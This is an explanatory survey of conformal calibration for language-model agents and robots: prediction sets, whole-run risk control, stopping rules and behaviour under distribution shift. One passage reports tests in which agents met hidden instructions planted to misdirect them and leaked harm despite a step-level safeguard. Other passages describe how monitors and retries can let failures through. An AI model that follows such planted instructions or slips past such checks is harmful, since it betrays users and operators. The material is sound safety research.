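In the calibration scenarios, all earlier actions are assumed to be correct, but a robot in use may have made mistakes. The proof handles this by considering each run only up to its first miss, the first time a set leaves out the correct option. Until then, the correct option is either the only one in the set or the one the person picks, so the robot stays in situations like those in the calibration data. After a miss, it may face situations unlike those in the data, but the guarantee already counts that run as a failure.

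In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their stated probabilities sum to a chosen total. They tuned that total so that both methods planned equally well.

| | KnowNo | Simpler method | No help |
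|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps with a request for help | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with a request for help | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The success rate is consistent with the target, though 50 trials leave a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But the robot needed a person's help in nearly every trial. A robot that always asks for help would also satisfy the guarantee, so the help rate is the better measure of how useful the method is.

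The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes all relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The last assumption failed in a kitchen test with a mobile robot. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of requests for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that its prediction sets more often contain a single option, and reports substantially fewer requests. Developers calibrate the model after fine-tuning, so the coverage guarantee still applies.

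### Stages that cannot be calibrated together

Largest-score calibration requires the scores of all stages on the same runs. An operator who buys the stages from different vendors may only have a log of which stages failed. Li studies this situation for security software in which one language model classifies network traffic and another identifies the variant of an attack. With two stages, the failure rate of the run is exactly

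P(run fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the stages and q is the share of runs in which both fail. The union bound ignores q. To certify a lower risk, the operator has to show from audited runs that q is above some minimum.

Li proves that subtracting overlaps from the sum of the stages' failure rates gives a valid upper bound if the subtracted pairs connect all the stages without forming a loop. With three stages, this means subtracting two overlaps. Subtracting all three can give a number below the true failure rate. For example, if the same 10% of runs fail at all three stages, the true failure rate is 10%. Subtracting two overlaps gives 30% − 20% = 10%, but subtracting all three gives 30% − 30% = 0.

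Data on pairs of stages generally cannot determine the exact risk that a run fails. Li constructs two pipelines in which each of three stages fails in 50% of runs and each pair of stages fails together in 27%. Yet 73% of runs fail in one pipeline and 96% in the other.

Audits also need many runs. If q is 1%, an audit needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. Showing that the total risk meets a target takes more runs. If the true risk is 8% and the target is 10%, an exact binomial bound at 95% confidence needs roughly 2,200 runs for a 95% chance of showing that the target is met. Li's simpler general formula requires about 15,000.

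In tests with six language models and two datasets, giving each of the two stages half of a 10% error budget gave an average run coverage of 92.7%. Counting failed runs directly gave a limit on the risk 13.7% lower than the union bound when the audit was large enough, but higher than the union bound when the audit was small. Combining separate estimates for the stages and their overlap improved the limit by only 0.6% on average. An operator who can observe whole runs should therefore audit them directly.

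Li also warns against overstating the dependence. If the first stage's category determines which labels the second stage can choose from, a wrong category forces a second error. The failures then appear almost perfectly correlated, even if the two models share no weaknesses.

### The whole run as one case

Calibrating on complete runs does not require every step to be correct. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, use conformal risk control, which keeps an average loss below a target, to decide which runs an agent may finish without intervention. Each step, such as retrieving a document or calling a tool, gets a risk score between 0 and 1. The method combines the scores into

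S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) ⋯ (1 − S_T).

Step scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give a run score of about 0.32. The formula treats the steps as independent, but this does not affect the guarantee, because the threshold comes from the results of whole runs.

The system accepts a run if its score is at or below a threshold λ and intervenes otherwise. The loss is 1 if it accepts a run that failed and 0 otherwise. The method picks the largest λ that satisfies the usual condition for conformal risk control. With 99 calibration runs and a target α of 8%, this allows at most seven accepted failures among the calibration runs. If the next run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that it fails and the system accepts it is at most α. As with largest-score calibration, the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

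The limit is a percentage of all runs, so the problem of selected cases applies here too. If the system accepts only 20% of runs, an 8% limit allows up to 40% of those to be failures.

Opoku and Banahene count a run as a failure if any important step failed, even if the final answer looks right. Suppose a system accepts 600 of 1,000 runs. Thirty of those have a wrong answer, and another 60 have an acceptable answer based on a document that does not support it. As a share of all 1,000 runs, checking only the answers gives a risk of 3%, while checking whole runs gives 9%. Whether the other 60 runs matter depends on the use. An unsupported answer that happens to be right may be harmless in a quiz but unacceptable in a medical report.

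Early errors can also cause wrong answers later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but in most of these runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Checking earlier steps could therefore catch many failures. But the study includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how many false alarms such checks would raise in successful ones.

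Opoku and Banahene's most realistic test used an agent that retrieves passages, sometimes calls a counting tool, and checks whether a passage supports its answer. The tools were deterministic, and the test did not use a commercial language model. In the second half, the researchers made retrieval much harder.

| Calibrated score | Accepted failures (target 8%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
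| Prompt and retrieval | 14.5% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% |
| Whole run, adjusted for the harder tasks | 5.5% |

Scoring the whole run did not meet the target on its own, and it did worse than scoring only the prompt and retrieval. The method met the target only with the adjustment for the harder tasks, and the exact guarantee does not cover this change in conditions. The full method also intervened in 86% of runs. If the 5.5% follows the paper's definition of the loss, about 40% of the runs it accepted were failures. The test was severe because retrieval failed in 91% of the harder tasks, but a user would still have little reason to trust an accepted answer.

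A guarantee of a low average rate of harmful steps is a poor substitute for a guarantee on whole runs. A run of 20 actions that leaks a password once has a harmful-step rate of only 5%. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recorded runs in which an agent encountered hidden instructions meant to misdirect it. Calibrating on the rate of harmful steps kept that rate within its limit, but at three of the four reported settings, the share of runs with harm was 13% or 23%, the same as without any safeguard.

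Rejecting a whole run because of a late error can waste the correct steps before it. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the opening part of a chain of reasoning, up to the first step whose risk score exceeds a threshold. The method calibrates the threshold on whole chains so that the part it keeps contains an error with probability at most α. With α set to 5% on school mathematics problems, it kept 82% of steps on average, compared with 78% for accepting or rejecting whole chains. The difference is within the experiment's uncertainty, but the kept steps also give a person or another model a place to resume the work.

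### When an intervention changes the rest of the run

Developers often test a stopping rule by replaying old runs and checking where it would have stopped them. Yu and colleagues prove that a replay gives the same result as live use if the rule does not affect the agent before stopping the run. The agent then takes the same actions up to that point, given the same random choices and environment.

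Warning the agent, changing its prompt or asking it to try again breaks this equivalence, because the agent's later steps respond to these changes. Opoku and Banahene's interventions include retrieving again and calling a safer tool. Their loss is zero once the system intervenes, so it does not count a failure after the second retrieval.

Retries can also let more failed retrievals past the threshold. Suppose 8% of failed retrievals receive a score low enough to pass. If the agent retries until a result passes, and three independent attempts all fail, the probability that it accepts one of them is 1 − 0.92³, or 22%. Calibration runs with a single attempt would show only 8%.

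The calibration runs must therefore come from an agent operating under the same rule, with its warnings and retries active. This makes the threshold hard to choose, because it determines when the agent retries, and runs collected at one threshold do not show what would happen at another. A safe procedure is to fix the entire rule, including the threshold, and then collect fresh runs to bound its failure rate. If the developer changes the rule after seeing the result, the new version needs fresh runs too.

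KnowNo avoids this problem only because it assumes that people answer correctly. A correct answer returns the robot to the path in the calibration data. If the person gives a wrong answer, or one that changes the task, those data no longer represent the rest of the run.

### Confidence during long runs

A system that stops runs early needs a forecast of success while each run is still in progress. Lin and colleagues define calibration for such forecasts separately at each step. For example, among the runs that reach step 20 with a forecast of 70%, 70% should eventually succeed. An average over all steps can hide large errors in opposite directions at different steps.

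At every step, agents estimated how likely the run was to succeed. In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were on average 12 percentage points too low during the first ten steps and 42 points too high during the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's were 30 points too high at the start and 83 points too high at the end. Selection probably explains part of this pattern. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs that reach step 40 eventually fail, and a forecast that stays the same becomes too high.

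The same pattern appeared in shorter runs. On 300 questions that required searching several documents, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating on all steps together reduced the overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left the late errors almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly but was overconfident at every step, with an overall calibration error of 24.8 points.

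In the household tasks, the number of steps already taken predicted success better than the agent's own forecasts did. Given one successful and one failed run, a forecast based only on the step number ranked the successful one higher about 76% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts did so 53% of the time and Llama's only 29%, which is worse than chance. Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error to almost zero by turning its forecasts into a nearly constant base rate, which is no help in deciding which runs to stop. On the document questions, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, so developers have to test forecasts on their own tasks.

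A warning also has to come early to be useful. In household runs with at least one wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. Reported confidence in that action was about 85% for both models. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but at most 10% succeeded, because correcting the error had used up too many of the 50 steps. These long runs involved only small models, and the test of Gemini covered runs of about three steps, so it is unclear how well stronger models forecast success over long tasks.

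## When the environment changes after calibration

Calibrating on whole runs accounts for the dependence between steps, but new runs must still resemble the calibration runs. They can stop resembling them for reasons unrelated to the decisions, for example when a hospital begins to admit older patients or a network carries new kinds of traffic. Changes caused by the agent's own choices, people's reactions or an attacker raise further problems because they depend on the decisions.

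### How much coverage a change can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same cases. If the calibration cases are independent draws from P and the new case is an independent draw from Q, coverage is at least 1 − α − d(P, Q). The proof has three steps:

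1. Fix the calibration data, and with them the threshold. Whether a new case's set contains the truth now depends only on that case, so "the set contains the truth" is an event A.
2. By the definition of the distance, Q(A) is at least P(A) − d(P, Q).
3. Average both sides over all possible calibration samples. The average of P(A) is the ordinary coverage, which is at least 1 − α.

The bound can be almost exact. Suppose 10% of new patients have a disease that never occurred in the calibration data, and the prediction sets never include it. The distance d(P, Q) is 0.1 and coverage falls from 90% to 81%, while the bound guarantees 80%. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) apply the same argument to losses in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, showing that the average of a loss between 0 and B changes by at most B · d(P, Q).

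The bound is often far below the actual coverage. Suppose 80% of the calibration patients are under 65, and the sets cover 95% of these patients and 75% of the older ones, or 91% overall. If half of the new patients are 65 or over, coverage falls to 85%. The distance between the two populations is 0.3, so the bound guarantees only 60%.

Coverage depends only on whether a score exceeds the threshold, so comparing the distributions of the scores is enough. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) measure the change by the largest difference, at any one value, between the shares of old and new scores below that value. This difference is never larger than the total variation distance and can be much smaller.

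Operators rarely know either quantity. The total variation distance depends on the outcomes of the new cases, which are usually unknown when the system has to act. Even the distance between the inputs alone is hard to estimate, because two samples of photographs will have no photograph in common and so look completely different even if they come from the same distribution. The gap between score distributions is easier to estimate, but it also requires outcomes. With 100 labelled new cases, the operator can determine the new score distribution to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. Those cases would also be enough to compute a new threshold, which makes the bound unnecessary.

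### Intrusion detectors on another network's traffic

Li tested what happens to the first stage of the security pipeline when the traffic changes. Six language models, each fine-tuned and calibrated on one intrusion dataset, classified 2,000 network flows from another into the same five categories. Repeating this with the datasets swapped gave 12 tests. In all of them, the sets missed the true category for every flow, although the top category was correct for 0.6% to 78% of flows, depending on the test.

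On familiar traffic, the models had given the right answer a probability close to 100%, so calibration produced very strict thresholds. One model's threshold excluded any category with a probability below 98.8%, but on the new traffic the model never gave the true category more than 86.6%. A model can therefore rank the categories correctly and still have zero coverage. By the basic bound, the total variation distance must have been at least 0.9.

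The failure was easy to notice because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. An empty set never contains the true category, so with a 10% error target and no shift, at most about 10% of sets should be empty. An operator can check the share of empty sets without knowing any outcomes. If the system passes empty sets to analysts, this shift mainly creates extra work. But this warning sign depends on the model losing confidence. A model that becomes confidently wrong produces sets with a single category, which look normal.

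### Reweighting when only the inputs change

Some shifts change which cases occur but not how outcomes depend on the inputs. In the hospital example, the new patients are older, but a patient with given features is as likely to be ill as before. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for such a shift by giving each calibration case a weight equal to the density ratio:

w(x) = density of x among new cases / density of x among calibration cases.

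With 100 calibration patients, the ordinary threshold is the 91st smallest score, so nine scores lie above it.

| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration patients | 80 | 20 |
| Share of new patients | 50% | 50% |
| Density ratio | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |
| Patients with scores above the threshold | 4 | 5 |
| Total weight of these patients | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The weights of all calibration patients sum to 100, and the patients above the threshold account for 15, which matches the 15% of new patients whose sets would miss. For a 10% target, the weighted method raises the threshold until at most 10% of the total weight, including the new patient's own, lies above it. If the new patient is 65 or over, their weight of 2.5 brings the total to 102.5, so the limit is 10.25. The method counts the new patient's weight as above the threshold, which leaves 10.25 − 2.5 = 7.75 for the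 calibration patients. Four younger patients and two older ones would fit, with a combined weight of 7.5.

The proof uses the rank argument, but with unequal probabilities. If we pool the new case with the calibration cases and don't know which one is new, the probability that any given case is the new one is proportional to its weight. The new case's score therefore exceeds the weighted threshold with probability at most 10%. Weighting restores coverage for the new population as a whole, but still not for each age group.

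Using the wrong density ratio amounts to calibrating for the wrong population. Suppose the hospital expects 30% of new patients to be 65 or over, but the true share is 50%. The distance between the two mixes is 0.2, so the basic bound guarantees only 70% coverage. The actual loss may be smaller. If the sets cover 96% of younger and 76% of older patients, coverage is 90% for the expected mix and 86% for the true one. With two age groups, the ratio can be found by counting, but for images or long texts it has to come from a model, such as one trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* requires this ratio as an input, and *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) presents a method intended to make the approach workable for inputs with many features.

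Weighting also makes coverage more variable, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the threshold. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases. The usual formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the hospital example this gives 100²/156.25 = 64, so the 100 patients provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

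Some formal bounds are much more pessimistic than the rule of thumb. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a density ratio of about 21 in one group and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. These ratios imply that the group makes up about 1 in 2,000 of the old cases and 1% of the new ones, so by the rule of thumb the effective sample shrinks by only about a sixth.

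Weighting by inputs cannot help when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a new virus strain may make the same symptoms more dangerous without changing the mix of patients. All density ratios are then 1, so the method keeps the outdated threshold.

### Weights for gradual drift

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound for any kind of change, using weights that the developer fixes in advance. A developer who expects gradual drift, for example, can give recent cases more weight. Let Z be the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ the same sequence with case i and the new case exchanged. Then

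coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The weighted threshold is set so that cases scoring above it hold at most a share α of the total weight. The proof swaps the new case with each calibration case in turn, and each swap changes the probability of any event by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). If the data are exchangeable, all these distances are zero, and the weights do not weaken the coverage guarantee.

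For independent cases, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per step and there are 1,000 calibration cases. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of 10 percentage points. If each case instead has 99% of the weight of the one after it, the bound allows a loss of only about 2 points, but the effective sample shrinks to about 200 cases.

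Farinhas and colleagues extend the bound to conformal risk control. They also explain that developers should not choose weights only to minimise the permitted loss of coverage, because setting all calibration weights to zero would achieve this but make the method ignore the data. Their compromise favours weights that are spread out, and for steady drift it leads to the geometric weights used above. The drift rate is still an assumption. If it is actually 0.001 per step, the permitted loss is 20 points instead of 2.

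### Planning with synthetic calibration data

An agent that can observe how conditions have changed may be able to recalibrate before it has any outcomes. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, propose this for a car whose surroundings vary with an observable quantity, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate prediction errors for a given value of that quantity. The car measures the value, generates matching errors, and uses them to compute its safety regions.

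The synthetic errors will not match the real ones exactly, so the planner enlarges its regions by a margin. The usual safety guarantee holds if the margin is based on a distance at least as large as the true mismatch and the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step.

The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other vehicles. The observed quantity was their average sideways speed, not traffic density. Of ten environments with progressively larger shifts, the researchers used five to train the diffusion model and kept the other five as new conditions. They compared four planners with a target of 90%:

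- **Fixed calibration data:** without replanning, the car frequently violated the safety distance.
- **Synthetic data without a margin:** violations still occurred.
- **Synthetic data with a margin estimated from test data:** coverage met the target in all ten environments, and the car almost always kept its distance.
- **Synthetic data with a margin from a theoretical bound:** the results were similarly good.

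Replanning reduced collisions even when coverage fell below the target, because the car could correct its course as the other vehicles moved. Low coverage therefore does not always lead to an accident.

The margin is the weak point because the size of the mismatch is again unknown without data from the new conditions. Rahaman and colleagues suggest borrowing data from the most similar conditions already seen. This is plausible in their test, where four of the five new environments lay between training environments, but it gives little protection against conditions outside that range. Speed is another obstacle. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, each planning step took just under half a second to compute, while the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second.

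### Adjusting the error level online

When outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, a system can correct itself without a model of the change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) does this by changing the error level used to compute the threshold. Let α be the target, αₜ the level at step t, and eₜ equal to 1 if the set at step t misses and 0 otherwise. The update is

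αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.1 points. If the level drops to zero or below, the set contains every outcome. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty.

Adding up the updates over T steps cancels all the intermediate levels:

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ summed over the whole sequence gives α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses).

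Rearranging this shows that

number of misses − Tα = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ.

When the level is below 0, the set contains everything, so it cannot miss and the level rises. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. Since no step is larger than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it starts at 10% and γ is 0.01, there can be at most 11 more misses than intended, or 91 fewer. The share of misses must then lie between 0.9% and 11.1% after 1,000 steps, and between 9.1% and 10.1% after 10,000.

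A common variant updates the threshold directly, as Humbert and colleagues do for selected cases. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that, for scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.01, the number of misses differs from the target by at most 101. That is 10.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.01 after 10,000. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (Podkopaev, Xu and Lee, 2024) points out that this variant needs bounded scores, because otherwise every outcome could lie just outside the reported interval.

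These limits need no assumption about how the data arise, but the system must receive the true outcome after each prediction. This is realistic for electricity demand but not for intrusions that nobody discovers. Podkopaev and colleagues note that large step sizes can make the sets alternate between far too small and far too large while average coverage looks right, and small ones can be slow to adapt to a change. Their alternative, based on betting strategies, does not require the developer to choose a step size.

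### What long-run coverage leaves open

Sets that don't depend on the case at hand can achieve long-run coverage, just as they can achieve marginal coverage. A system that repeatedly reports nine sets containing every outcome and then one empty set has exactly 90% long-run coverage. A planner using the max-min rule would make the same cautious choice nine times and then have no constraint on the tenth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

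Liang and colleagues propose a stricter measure called regret. It is based on the probability, at each step, that the set contains the truth, given everything observed before. Regret is the sum of the distances between these probabilities and the target. In the example, the distance is 10 percentage points at nine steps and 90 at the tenth, an average of 18 points per step that does not shrink over time. Low regret implies good long-run coverage, because the average coverage cannot be further from the target than the average distance, but the example shows that the converse is false.

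While conditions appear stable, their method recomputes its threshold after 3 steps, then after another 9, another 27 and so on, each time from the latest batch of cases. After each outcome, it checks every recent stretch of steps for more or fewer misses than chance would explain. If it finds such a stretch, it discards the old calibration data and starts again. If the cases are independent and the model was trained on separate data, the regret over T steps with N abrupt changes grows roughly as √((N + 1)T). For a fixed number of changes, the average distance from the target therefore roughly halves when the sequence is four times as long. No method of this type can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

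This result concerns growth rates, and a practical system needs a more sensitive alarm than the one in the theorem. With the theorem's constants and a 10% error target, the alarm would take more than 7,000 steps to trigger a restart even if every step were a miss.

Gui and colleagues show that strict control of the long-run average can make individual sets worse. If the data do not change and a perfect system misses independently 10% of the time, its number of misses after 10,000 steps has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. Online adjustment with the settings above always keeps the number of misses from exceeding 1,000 by more than 11, which it can only do by repeatedly departing from the perfect sets.

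The loss is the number of steps at which a system and a perfect one disagree about whether to include the true outcome. Over T steps, learning the right threshold from data already causes on the order of √T disagreements. Limiting the excess or shortfall in misses does not increase this order if the limit grows at least as fast as √T, but a tighter limit does. If the limit stays constant, the number of disagreements grows in proportion to T, so the sets never stabilize.

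A simple method achieves the best possible growth rate. It uses ordinary conformal sets until one more miss would exceed the limit, and then reports a set containing every outcome. If there have been too few misses, it reports an empty set to force one. In simulations of 250,000 steps, this method disagreed with the perfect system less often than online adjustment with shrinking step sizes did under the same long-run guarantee.

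A deliberately empty set improves the statistic but doesn't help the person who has to act on the set. The theory also covers separate limits for too many and too few misses, and the looser limit determines the penalty. A user who only wants protection against too many misses can therefore set a strict upper limit and a loose lower one without increasing the order of the penalty.

### Adjusting the decision directly

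Sets that recover their coverage may still be a poor guide to action. A robot that mispredicts a distant pedestrian would enlarge all its sets and perhaps stop, although the mistake had nothing to do with its route. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the online update to the decision rule instead of the prediction set. A number λ controls how boldly the system acts, and after each decision with loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1,

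λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the target for the average loss. The same cancellation as before shows that the average loss after t steps is ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

To turn this into a bound, λ must not be able to fall indefinitely. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is a safe value λ_safe. If λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens. The average loss over the first t steps is then at most

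ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

With λ₁ − λ_safe = 1, η = 0.05 and K = 10, the excess over the target is at most 3 percentage points after 1,000 steps. A safe prediction set always exists, because the set can include every possible outcome, but a safe action may not. For example, a car that has already entered an intersection may have no manoeuvre that keeps it safe whatever the other cars do.

The main experiment replayed drone footage of a busy path, with a simulated robot crossing the scene. The controller's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The comparison method adjusted prediction sets online and kept the robot out of them.

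| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Adjusted prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes, in all three |
| Decision controller, smallest step size | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Decision controller, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | 3.6–4.0 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | No |

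The controller reached the goal faster than the planners that used prediction sets, and it avoided collisions when its steps were large enough. But every planner in the table met the two-metre target on average, including the one that ignored people, so the guarantee did not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. The footage also came from a single recorded scene, so people could not step aside, and some of the comparison method's collisions happened because people walked into a stopped robot.

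An average is a more natural target in the other two experiments. On a simulated assembly line, the controller set the speed of a conveyor belt so that a robot would miss at most 5% of items. Over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, it stayed within this limit and achieved about as many successful grasps as a controller given the right speed in advance. Two standard learning algorithms exceeded the limit. In simulated stock trading, the controller kept yearly losses within 25% whether the return forecasts were good or bad, although the limit did not ensure a good return when they were bad.

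Rahaman and colleagues later decided against adjusting their planner's prediction sets online, because a guarantee that holds on average over time does not ensure safety at any particular moment.

### Decisions that cannot be repeated

A limit on average failures suits a factory, which can make up for a bad hour with a good week, but correct decisions about later patients do not help a patient who dies after a wrong discharge. The long-run bounds guarantee nothing about a single decision. With the settings above, online adjustment allows up to 11 more misses than the target, so all of the first 12 sets could miss without violating the bound.

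A very low target does not solve the problem. If a disaster has a loss of 1 and the target is 1 in 10,000, a single disaster accounts for all the loss allowed over 10,000 steps, and it can still happen at the first step. The update rule also lowers λ only after a loss. Without losses, λ keeps rising and the system takes more risk. With a target of 5% and η = 0.05, λ rises by 0.0025 at each step without a loss, so 400 such steps raise it by 1. If the only possible loss is a disaster, the system takes more and more risk until one occurs.

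A loss that also counts near misses, such as coming close to a pedestrian, lets the controller retreat earlier. A developer can also use online adjustment for reversible decisions and require stronger evidence before irreversible ones, such as recent calibration data from the same conditions or a safety margin that covers a plausible range of shifts. Both kinds of evidence rely on assumptions about the environment that online adjustment avoids. Without such assumptions, however, no method can limit the risk of the next decision unless an available action is safe for every outcome.

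## When the agent's own choices change the cases it meets

An agent that changes its policy also changes its failure rate, even if the world stays the same. Suppose action A fails 1% of the time, while action B fails 20% of the time but earns more when it works. A policy that uses B in 10% of cases fails in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of cases. If the agent then uses B in 60% of cases, the failure rate rises to 12.4%. Neither action has become riskier, so monitoring each action's failure rate separately would not detect the increase.

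This shift is easier to handle than an outside change because the agent knows its own action probabilities. The operator can weight past cases by the density ratio, which here is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The ratio is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for B. Suppose a log of 1,000 cases contains 900 uses of A with 9 failures and 100 uses of B with 20 failures. The weighted number of failures is 9 × 0.44 + 20 × 6 = 124, so the operator can predict a failure rate of 12.4% before trying the new policy. But the weighting makes the estimate less precise. By the usual rule of thumb, it is about as precise as an estimate from 265 equally weighted cases.

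### Designed proteins and repeated queries

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this situation feedback covariate shift. The choice of the next input depends on the data collected so far, but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays fixed. In their main example, an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose a better one. The model doesn't affect how brightly a given protein glows, but the proteins it proposes tend to be unlike those in its training data.

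The new protein depends on the training data, so ordinary density-ratio weights are not quite right. The rank argument depends on how likely each case is to be the new one. If an old protein had been the new one, the model would have trained on the designed protein in its place and would have drawn its proposals from a different distribution. The method therefore computes a separate design distribution for each such exchange and each candidate outcome. For some models, including linear ones, a formula avoids most of the retraining. With plenty of data, the engineer can instead train the model on separate data and use ordinary weights.

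The theorem assumes that the engineer knows the probability of each protein under both the original sampling procedure and the design procedure. It also requires that the original procedure could have produced any protein the design procedure might propose. These assumptions are realistic in protein engineering, where laboratories often create the first batch through random mutations with known probabilities.

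Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with measured brightness. For blue fluorescence, coverage was close to the 90% target and never above 92.4%. But with few training proteins and bold design settings, many intervals spanned the entire range of brightness. In a second test, on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, more than 17% of the prediction sets were infinite at the boldest setting. Sets this wide were valid but useless for choosing among those proteins, although their size indicated that the design had moved too far from the data.

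Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, studied an agent whose action probabilities have no known formula. Bayesian optimisation repeatedly tests the input that a model rates as most promising, usually found by numerical search. They drew samples from a distribution that favours promising inputs and trained a classifier to distinguish these samples from past data, which gave an estimate of the density ratio between the two. The procedure is circular because the ratio affects the prediction sets, the sets affect which inputs look promising, and those inputs determine the ratio. They therefore started with a ratio of 1 everywhere and updated the ratio and the samples in turn.

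The coverage theorem doesn't apply once the optimiser has collected its own data, but coverage stayed close to the target in tests on two artificial functions with 20 input variables. The optimiser's ordinary Bayesian intervals had reasonable coverage on held-out past data but very erratic coverage on the points it chose to test. A check on past data can therefore miss errors in the region the agent is about to explore.

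In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues extended the theory to many rounds, assuming the agent's query probabilities are known in every round. The probability of a sequence of cases is a product of query probabilities and outcome probabilities. Reordering the cases doesn't change the product of the outcome probabilities, so that product cancels, and the weights depend only on probabilities the agent controls.

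Computing the exact weights requires summing over possible orderings, which for 32 initial cases and ten rounds means about 5 quadrillion terms. The researchers approximated the sum using only the most recent rounds. In simulated protein design with a neural network, accounting for three or four rounds kept coverage at the target for all ten rounds, while coverage fell below it with methods that accounted for one round or none. Some intervals were still infinitely wide. Limiting how far the agent's queries could shift kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

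### Fixed policies and selected policies

All these guarantees apply to a policy chosen without looking at the prediction sets. Yet Fannjiang and colleagues recommend comparing the sets under several design settings and choosing one that balances predicted performance and uncertainty well. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that the coverage guarantee then no longer holds, because using the sets to pick the policy makes the policy depend on the calibration data in a way that the weights do not account for.

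Picking the boldest policy that looks safe favours policies with underestimated risks. Suppose the operator accepts a 10% failure rate and can choose any share of B. The log contains 100 uses of B, and by chance it might show 15 or 25 failures instead of the expected 20.

- **15 failures:** B appears to fail 15% of the time, so the operator thinks it can be used in 64% of cases. The true failure rate is then 13.2%.
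- **25 failures:** B appears to fail 25% of the time, so the operator uses it in only 37.5% of cases. The true failure rate is 8.1%.

The two estimates of B's risk are right on average, but the two resulting failure rates average 10.7%. The errors don't cancel, because the agent uses B most when the log-based estimate of its risk is too low. This is the optimizer's curse, applied to policies instead of single options.

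### Capping the change in policy

Conformal policy control makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It needs a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most α, and an optimised policy π, which may be unsafe. In the first round, it works as follows:

1. Run the safe policy and record its actions and losses. Use part of the record to train the optimised policy and keep the rest for calibration.
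2. For each action a in situation x, compute the likelihood ratio π(a | x)/π₀(a | x).
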